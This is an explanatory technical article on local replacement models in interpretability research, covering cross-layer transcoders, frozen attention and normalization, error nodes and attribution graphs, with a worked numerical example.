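# Local Replacement Models: Frozen Attention, Frozen Normalization and Error Nodes

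## What does a transcoder replace inside a transformer?

A local replacement model is a version of a language model rewritten for a single prompt. On that prompt, it gives the same output as the original trained network, called the *underlying model*, but its units tend to stand for one describable thing each, such as the state of Texas or a word beginning with the letter A. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, use these models to trace how a language model arrived at a particular next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the construction in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

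In every layer of the underlying model, a transcoder, which is a second trained network, replaces the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The rest of the layer stays. The reason for replacing the MLP rather than another component depends on how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes.

### Inside one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position, a running vector to which every layer adds twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions as

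$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention, and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving the layer. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier components have written. Components read from the stream through one linear map and write to it through another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that multiplying an early component's output weights by a later component's input weights therefore gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers separate them.

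Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head compares that position's query vector with the key vectors of the same position and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors of those positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. How much the head draws from each position can be separated from what it copies, because once the pattern is fixed, the output is a linear function of the residual streams at those positions.

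The MLP works on one position at a time. In its textbook form it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the residual stream to a wider layer of neurons, typically four times the stream's width. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Then $W_2$ maps the neurons back to the stream's width. The survey associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing.

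The equations above leave out normalization. A typical model rescales the input vector before attention and the MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. Apart from the division, these steps are linear and can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

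A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step between embeddings and logits: the attention softmax, the division in normalization, and the MLP's activation function. They matter because they make contributions hard to separate. A linear function of a sum equals the sum of the function applied to each part, so a researcher can say exactly how much each part contributed. A nonlinear function doesn't allow this. Suppose a neuron stays at zero until its input passes 1, and two sources each supply 0.6. Together they activate the neuron, but neither would alone, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

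A simple way to remove the nonlinearities in softmax and normalization is to record the attention weights and normalization divisors on the prompt being studied and treat them as constants. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method, these are the only nonlinearities left to remove once transcoders replace the MLPs. Treating the MLP outputs as constants too would discard much of the computation the researcher wants to explain, so the MLPs need a substitute.

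### Why neurons and sparse autoencoders fall short

The natural units for describing an MLP are its neurons, but in language models many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one explanation. A network that must represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions then appear slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

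To show that this happens, they trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When five features were nearly always active, a network with two dimensions and a ReLU at its output kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, the network stored extra ones, with some interference between them. A linear network never did this. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, a list of active neurons is hard to read.

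A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides more readable units. It encodes a vector from inside the network as a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. But an SAE only describes the network's state at one place. As Ameisen and colleagues write, SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations."

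Suppose a researcher has one set of SAE features before an MLP and another set after it, and wants to know which of the first produce which of the second. Between them lies the whole MLP, and a typical SAE feature is a dense combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out what goes wrong. A standard estimate of the influence of an earlier feature $z$ on a later feature $z'$ is

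$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}$$

The gradient runs through the MLP, so it changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature can be active in other sentences without the later one.

### From states to steps

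A transcoder has the same two-part shape as an SAE but a different target. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The training loss is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1$. The first term penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation.

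Other researchers had proposed the idea earlier without exploring it. Dunefsky and colleagues turned it into a way of tracing circuits, the chains of interacting units behind a behaviour. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$ is

$$z^{(l,i)}(x)\,\left(f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

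Only the first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the prompt. The second is a dot product of two fixed vectors, so a researcher can compute it once from the weights. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later feature's *preactivation*, its input before the threshold. Contributions that pass through an attention head have the same form, with the attention weight and the head's copying matrix as extra factors. The transcoder still contains a nonlinearity, but it applies within each feature. If attention and normalization are constant, there are only sums and fixed multiplications between one feature's activation and the next feature's preactivation.

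The fixed factors are informative even before looking at any input text. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggest European, mainly Polish, surnames. The change of target does not seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, though the samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

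### Features that write to many layers

The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues are *per-layer transcoders* (PLTs), in which a feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Its features also read the residual stream at one layer, but they contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The encoder is

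$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell\right)$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations there. JumpReLU compares each preactivation with a threshold that the feature has learned. Above the threshold it passes the value on unchanged; otherwise it returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

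$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors through which features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer CLT has sixteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18, which may all point in different directions. Some implementations add bias terms, including the open-source training library presented in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026).

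Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\left\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\right\|\,a^\ell_i\right)$$

In the first, $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output and $L$ is the number of layers. In the second, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a^\ell_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the concatenation of all that feature's decoder vectors. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how quickly the tanh levels off. Because tanh never exceeds 1, each feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strongly it activates, so the penalty roughly counts active features. A true count would be useless for training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.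 Without the decoder norm, the CLT could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match, leaving just as many features active.

Concatenating a feature's decoder vectors also reduces the sparsity penalty for writing to several layers. If a feature writes to four layers with a decoder of length 1 for each, the combined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate single-layer features with the same activation would be penalized for a total length of 4. The tanh widens the gap further. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

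The argument for such features is that they reduce repetition. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note that contained the first experiments with CLTs, described a hypothetical case in which two features combine to form a third and all three persist through later layers. Separate SAEs at each layer would give 13 features, joined by many arrows that show only that a feature persists. Features shared across layers would ideally give three. The same redundancy appears when a model strengthens a signal over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row with PLTs, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. For one capital-city analogy prompt, they found that paths of influence from the prompt's embeddings to the output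 logits averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

Shorter paths are easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. But they can be less faithful to the underlying model, which may take several steps to compute what the CLT computes in one. Lindsey and colleagues noted this risk from the start.

CLTs also need more compute. A CLT for $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while PLTs have $L$. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers, that is 136 matrices compared with 16. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for this model, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Both types remain in use, and whether the extra parameters are worthwhile depends on the application. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally beat PLTs of similar parameter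 count in tests on GPT-2, though not dramatically.

### The attribution graph

Researchers build local replacement models to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how the parts of the computation add up to the output for one prompt. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge is a direct linear effect, equal to the source feature's activation times the weight between source and target, which is fixed for that prompt. The edges arriving at a feature sum to its preactivation. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They run through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position and meet at a feature that promotes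 "DAG". The local replacement model holds attention patterns and normalization denominators constant because the edge effects would not otherwise be linear, and it includes error nodes because the graph would not otherwise account for the whole output.

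## Why does the trained replacement model need correcting on each prompt?

After training a CLT, a researcher can replace the model's MLPs with it and run everything else as before, recomputing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the *replacement model*. It has no frozen parts or error terms, so it runs on any text. It needs correcting because its predictions often differ from those of the underlying model.

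### How often the two models agree

To measure the agreement, Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, excluding its books. They sampled points where the 18-layer model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, which filters out the easiest tokens. In one passage, the word "coupled" follows "the optical fiber 104 is optically". With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the underlying model's in 50% of cases. PLTs and smaller CLTs did worse.

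The replacement model would probably do better than that figure on ordinary text, where many tokens are close to certain. But the figure also overstates the agreement in one respect, because the top tokens can match while the probabilities differ a lot. It is still low enough to matter, since a researcher who wants to know why the 18-layer model predicts "coupled" has a roughly even chance of getting a replacement model that predicts something else.

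The CLT reconstructs even single MLP outputs imperfectly. For the 18-layer model, its normalized reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%. If these are squared errors, as in the training loss, the error vector is about a third as long as the true output vector for the 18-layer model and nearly half as long for Haiku.

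### How errors build up

These figures describe a CLT that receives the underlying model's own activations. In the replacement model, only the first encoder does. The first reconstruction is slightly wrong, so the residual stream leaving that layer is slightly wrong too. The next layer's attention heads compute their queries and keys from this altered stream, so their attention weights shift and they may draw on different positions. The next encoder was trained only on true activations, but it now receives an input that the underlying model would not have produced on this prompt. The reconstruction at this layer therefore contains errors from both its own imperfect fit and the altered input, and these errors carry into later layers.

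Thresholds can make a small error much larger. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and should have a preactivation of 1.1. If earlier errors lower that to 0.9, JumpReLU returns 0 and the feature's whole contribution disappears. In a CLT, it disappears from every later layer the feature would have written to.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) shows the build-up directly by varying how many layers are replaced in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image half is a 12-layer transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra "class token" gathers information about the whole picture, and CLIP chooses the category name whose text vector is closest to the class token's final vector. The researchers trained CLTs on true activations, then replaced larger and larger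 blocks of MLPs, each ending at the last layer, with each reconstruction feeding into the next. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the version with larger patches classified correctly, on two image sets with 100 categories each.

| MLPs replaced, at all tokens | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 62.08 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 54.84 | 75.36 |
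| All 12 | 51.12 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five MLPs did not reduce accuracy, but replacing all twelve reduced it by more than ten percentage points on both sets. Poor reconstruction in the early layers can't fully explain the drop, because on CIFAR-100 the CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output, and its worst layers, at about 86%, were among the last five. Early errors do more harm because more layers still have to process them, while a late error at an image patch has few attention layers left through which to reach the class token. PLTs showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to 53.89% and 70.10% when they replaced every MLP, so the build-up of error isn't specific to cross-layer features.

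When the researchers replaced all twelve MLPs at the class token only, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 61.74%. They suggest that the class token draws on many layers, so it is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. It probably also helped that every patch still went through its true MLPs, so most of what the class token attended to was close to correct.

Modest differences in reconstruction can also have large effects once every layer's MLP is replaced. For the version of CLIP with smaller patches, one CLT left about 5% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on ImageNet-100, and replacing all the MLPs lowered accuracy from 84.34% to 83.12%. Another CLT, with a different rule for choosing active features, left about 9% unexplained, and accuracy fell to 70.78%. Choosing among 100 categories tolerates more error than predicting the next token from a large vocabulary, so these numbers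 don't apply to language models, but modest differences in reconstruction should have large effects there too.

Image generators add another way for errors to build up, because they run the same network several times and feed each result into the next run. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trained transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], notes that a small error in each block can grow over 16 layers and four runs. It therefore compared the original model with a version in which transcoders replaced 32 MLPs at once, without error correction, rather than rely on layer-by-layer scores.

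### Leaving the gap, training it away or filling it

If a researcher studied the replacement model without correcting it, then on prompts where the two models give different answers, the resulting circuit would explain an answer that the underlying model never gave. Even where the answers match, the replacement model would compute its feature activations from inputs that had drifted from the underlying model's.

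Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the drift by running the underlying model, recording its activations and computing every transcoder feature from those, so no transcoder reads another's output. Their method leaves out the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed. Their derivation assumes that the transcoder approximates the MLP well enough to stand in for it, and the contributions to a feature add up to the right total only if the error is zero. Otherwise part of the total is missing, and a circuit that accounts for nearly all of a feature's input would look much like one that accounts for half of it. The researchers acknowledged that the error "may lose key information". They measured fidelity by replacing one MLP at a time, so they couldn't show whether the error builds up across layers.

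Training better transcoders would shrink the gap between their outputs and the original MLPs' outputs, but closing it completely would defeat the purpose, since the original MLPs are already exact but unreadable. A transcoder is useful because only a few of its features are active at once, and this restriction limits its accuracy. Lowering the sparsity penalty would reduce the error, but more features would be active on every token, which would make the graph larger and slower to read.

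Adding features to the CLT helps without that drawback, but larger CLTs take more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they estimated that a CLT with 5 million features, trained on three times as much text, would take about 3,844 hours. Larger CLTs also tend to divide concepts more finely. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

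A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a better replacement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and passed the output through a trained linear map. This model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though its reconstruction error was substantially higher. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to match the final predictions as well as the MLP outputs, but it still shows that reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict how well the whole model will work.

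Even if the CLT matched the MLPs perfectly on the training data, it might have learned a different function, as Ameisen and colleagues note. Its outputs could then differ from the MLPs' on unfamiliar text, and unusual prompts are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

The remaining option is to correct the CLT's output separately for each prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, the researcher can run the underlying model and record the true MLP output at each token position and layer. Subtracting the CLT's reconstruction from each true output gives an error term, which the local replacement model adds back as a constant.

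Adding the error terms corrects the residual stream at every layer as well as the final prediction. At the first layer, the underlying model and the replacement model start from the same embeddings, so attention gives the same result in both. The reconstruction plus the error term equals the true MLP output, so the residual stream leaves the layer with its true value. The second layer therefore starts from the correct input, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer. Each encoder receives the kind of activation it was trained on, and each feature has the activation that the CLT assigns to the underlying model's actual state. The CLT still misses part of each MLP output, but the error term supplies that part, so the miss doesn't affect the next layer.

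Correcting only the logits would also produce the right prediction, but it would leave the drift in the middle of the network. A graph of the features there would describe a computation that had drifted and whose output was right only because of the added correction. Correcting every layer also shows where the CLT fell short, since the edges from error nodes measure how much of a feature's input the other features leave unexplained.

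### Where error terms came from

Error nodes predate CLTs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wrote each activation vector as a reconstruction plus an error and kept both in the circuit, so an effect on the output could come either from a feature or from what the features missed. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

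They also tested removing the error nodes from circuits for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does" or "do". Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors in MLP and attention outputs did less damage. That makes sense because a residual-stream SAE has to reproduce everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP error affects only what one layer adds. A CLT makes errors only in MLP outputs, but the 50% result shows that many of these together can still change the prediction.

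The early transcoder circuit algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues has no error nodes, though they mention in an appendix that these could be added, following Marks and colleagues. Around the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, inserted SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 small to make the paths through its MLPs and the copying part of attention linear. Ameisen and colleagues describe these two methods as the closest to their own and list error nodes among the differences.

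Each correction works for only one prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes, error terms are specific to an input. If a researcher changes a word near the start of the prompt, the MLP outputs at that position and later ones generally change, so the old error vectors no longer give the right correction.

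## How is a local replacement model built, step by step?

Building a local replacement model requires the underlying model, a transcoder already trained on it, and a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps, without further training.

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt. At each layer $\ell$ and position $c$, store the residual stream $x^\ell_c$ that the MLP reads, the MLP's output $y^\ell_c$, the normalization denominators and every head's attention pattern.
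2. Apply the CLT's encoder to each stored $x^\ell_c$ to get the feature activations $a^\ell_c$.
3. Add up everything that the active features at position $c$, in this layer and earlier ones, write to layer $\ell$. The sum is the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell_c$.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from the true output to get the error term, $e^\ell_c = y^\ell_c - \hat{y}^\ell_c$.
5. Put the network back together with the CLT in place of the MLPs, and with the stored patterns, denominators and error terms as constants.

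In step 2, no encoder has to wait for an earlier layer's reconstruction, so the researcher can process the layers in any order.

The error term is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. It has to record direction as well as size, because two reconstructions can be wrong by the same amount in different directions. There is one error vector for each position at each layer that has an MLP. The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so a ten-token prompt gives 17 × 10 = 170 error vectors.

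After step 5, the two additions that each layer makes to the residual stream become

$$h'_{\ell,c} = h_{\ell-1,c} + \sum_{k}\sum_{c'\le c}\bar{\alpha}^{\,\ell,k}_{c,c'}\,M_{\ell,k}\,\frac{h_{\ell-1,c'}}{\bar{d}_{\ell,c'}}, \qquad h_{\ell,c} = h'_{\ell,c} + \hat{y}^\ell_c + \bar{e}^{\,\ell}_c$$

Bars mark stored constants. The index $k$ runs over the layer's attention heads, and $\bar{\alpha}^{\,\ell,k}_{c,c'}$ is the weight that head $k$ at position $c$ puts on position $c'$. $M_{\ell,k}$ is the head's copying matrix, which combines its value and output matrices, and $\bar{d}_{\ell,c'}$ is the denominator of the normalization before attention. Any normalization before an encoder also divides by a stored constant. To keep them short, the equations are written for RMSNorm and leave out biases.

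The reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell_c$ has no bar because the new network computes it from its own residual stream. If a researcher changes an embedding or switches off a feature, later features can change, but the attention patterns, denominators and error terms stay fixed.

### A worked example

Consider a toy model with two token positions, A and B, and a residual stream of width 2. Its first layer has an MLP but no attention, so the MLP reads the embeddings directly. Its second layer has one attention head, followed by a normalization step and then a transcoder feature called $g$. This is the only normalization step in the toy, and it divides the vector by its Euclidean length. (A real RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is the length divided by the square root of the width.)

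The first layer's transcoder has one feature, $f$, with encoder (1, 1), threshold 2.5 and decoder (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the values at both positions after steps 1 to 4.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| True MLP output | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Stream after layer 1 | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Preactivation of $f$ | 3 | 2 |
| Activation of $f$ | 3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
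| Error term | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 1) |

At A, the preactivation of $f$ is 1 + 2 = 3, which is above the threshold, so $f$ writes 3 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 1.5). The true output is (2, 1), so the transcoder wrote too little in the first coordinate and too much in the second. At B, the preactivation is only 2, so $f$ writes nothing and the error term supplies the whole MLP output.

In the second layer, the attention head at B puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and it copies vectors unchanged. Its output is therefore 0.8 × (3, 3) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (2.8, 2.6). Adding this to the stream at B gives (4.8, 3.6), a vector of length 6, and dividing by 6 gives (0.8, 0.6). Feature $g$ has encoder (2, 1), so its preactivation is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

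The constants for step 5 are the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2, the length 6 and the two error vectors. When the reassembled toy model runs on the same embeddings, the stream after layer 1 is (1, 2) + (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (3, 3) at A and (2, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1) at B. Both match the original, so $g$ gets a preactivation of 2.2 again. With the same attention weights but no error terms, the stream entering the normalization step at B would be (4.4, 2.8) instead of (4.8, 3.6).

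### One network across all tokens

Ameisen and colleagues treat the reassembled model as one large neural network that spans every token of the prompt. Its inputs are the tokens, and its neurons are the features active on the prompt. A feature supplies one neuron for each position where it is active, so $f$ would supply two if it were active at both A and B. The largest 18-layer CLT has 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt gives about 880 neurons. Each error term works like a bias, adding a fixed amount to the preactivations downstream of it.

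The weight between two features is the sum over all routes from one to the other that run only through attention heads and the residual stream. A route that passes through a third feature doesn't count, because it appears in the network as two separate connections. A feature can connect only to features in later layers, at its own position or a later one.

In the toy, there is one route from $f$ at A to $g$ at B. The attention head multiplies $f$'s decoder vector by 0.8, and the normalization step divides the result by 6. Taking the dot product with $g$'s encoder gives

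$$\frac{0.8 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1)}{6} = 0.2$$

So each unit of $f$'s activation adds 0.2 to the preactivation of $g$. The underlying model doesn't store this number, and it applies only to this prompt, because the 0.8 and the 6 both come from the prompt. If B attended less to A in another sentence and the length stayed the same, the weight between the same two features would be smaller.

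The only nonlinear operation left in the network is the threshold that each feature applies to its preactivation. As long as the same features stay active, every preactivation is a linear function of the embeddings plus a constant. Ameisen and colleagues note that when researchers perturb the model to test it, features that were off on the original prompt may activate. A replacement model used for such tests therefore has to keep the whole transcoder, while the graph of an unperturbed prompt needs only the active features.

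### How stop-gradients do the freezing

A researcher can find the weights without assembling this network by hand, using a software library such as PyTorch. The library records the operations in a model's forward pass and can then run a backward pass, which computes how a chosen number would change if each earlier number changed slightly. A stop-gradient, written `.detach()` in PyTorch, leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant.

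*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that uses this method to draw attribution graphs. It puts stop-gradients on the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. The forward pass still gives the underlying model's values, but in the backward pass gradients flow only along the linear paths between features.

In the toy example, the backward pass starts from $g$'s encoder, which is (2, 1). Dividing by the constant 6 gives (0.33, 0.17) for the stream at B before normalization. Multiplying by the attention weight 0.8 gives (0.27, 0.13) for the stream at A after layer 1. Its dot product with $f$'s decoder is 0.2, the same weight as before. The same pass also produces the vectors needed for the embeddings and error terms, so one backward pass finds every edge into $g$.

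If the denominator had no stop-gradient, the backward pass would also include how a change in the stream at B alters the stream's length. The vector at B would then be (0.04, −0.05) instead of (0.33, 0.17), so the choice of what to freeze can greatly change the edges.

For a CLT of any size, Ameisen and colleagues write the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\left(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

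Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and the source and target sit at layers $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ and positions $c_s$ and $c_t$. The sum runs over the layers before $\ell_t$ that the source writes to. The matrix $J$ is the derivative with the stop-gradients in place, and it maps the target's encoder vector back to the residual stream at the source's position. $J$ equals a sum over all paths between the source and the target. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and a copying matrix. The number of paths grows very quickly with depth, but a backward pass adds them up without listing them.

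The MLP outputs can be held constant, even though the transcoder was built to explain them, because the features' activations are already known from step 2. Each feature can therefore serve as a source, and the formula gives its effect on the target directly. To learn what activated that feature, the researcher runs another backward pass from its own encoder. Tracing influence from one feature through a second to a third therefore takes two passes, and the graph shows it as two edges.

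Computing the graph therefore takes about one backward pass through the underlying model for each active feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce this computation by starting from the output logits and tracing back from the most influential features first, so they find the most important parts of the graph early.

### The version with per-layer transcoders

With PLTs, only step 3 changes, because the reconstruction no longer includes earlier layers, and the sum in the edge formula has only one term. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses this version on five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among other questions, it examines how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the noun.

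Each of these transcoders has 163,840 features and takes the MLP's input after normalization, as $g$ does in the toy example. Every path into a feature therefore includes division by the frozen denominator, and omitting that division would make the edge weights wrong even with the transcoder unchanged.

Another easy mistake is to reverse the sign of the error. The paper's appendix at one point writes the error node as reconstruction minus true output, but elsewhere it correctly describes the term the model adds back as true output minus reconstruction. With the wrong sign, the toy's MLP output at A would be (1.5, 1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), twice as far from the true output as the uncorrected reconstruction.

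The backward pass also needs a starting vector for each output logit. Hanna and Ameisen use the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so subtracting the average removes effects that shift every logit equally. They trace from the fewest top tokens that cover 95% of the probability, or from the top ten if that is fewer. They also limit the graph to the 7,500 most influential features. With these limits, the whole computation takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

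Memory can be a tighter limit than time because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. By default, the library by Hanna and colleagues keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed. It accepts both PLTs and CLTs, and the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists ready-made PLTs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the library, a model paired with its transcoders is called a `ReplacementModel`. This name can confuse readers because the library's graphs include error nodes and so describe the local replacement model.

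The procedure also works with other activation functions. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT for GPT-2 small with plain ReLU features instead of JumpReLU. They drew a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. To see how the features behaved more generally, they then ran the local replacement model on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years, repeating steps 1 to 4 for each.

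### Building one for an image generator

The appendix to *DifFRACT* describes the implementation in more detail, for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This model starts with a noisy image and removes the noise in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 blocks keep separate residual streams for the image and the text, which exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process the two together. The researchers replaced the image and text MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks with separate transcoders and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each local replacement model applies to one prompt at one denoising step.

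FLUX uses LayerNorm, and the researchers froze only its division, not the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{FrozenNorm}(x) = (x - \bar{x})\,\nu$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the current vector, which the model recomputes each time, and $\nu$ is one over the stored denominator. The mean doesn't need to be frozen because it is a linear function of the vector, so contributions still add up. Freezing it would also give the right output on the original prompt, but it would distort the edges. If a feature added 1 to every entry of the stream, LayerNorm would cancel that addition when it subtracted the mean. With a frozen mean, the addition would pass through, and the edges would attribute to the feature an effect it doesn't have.

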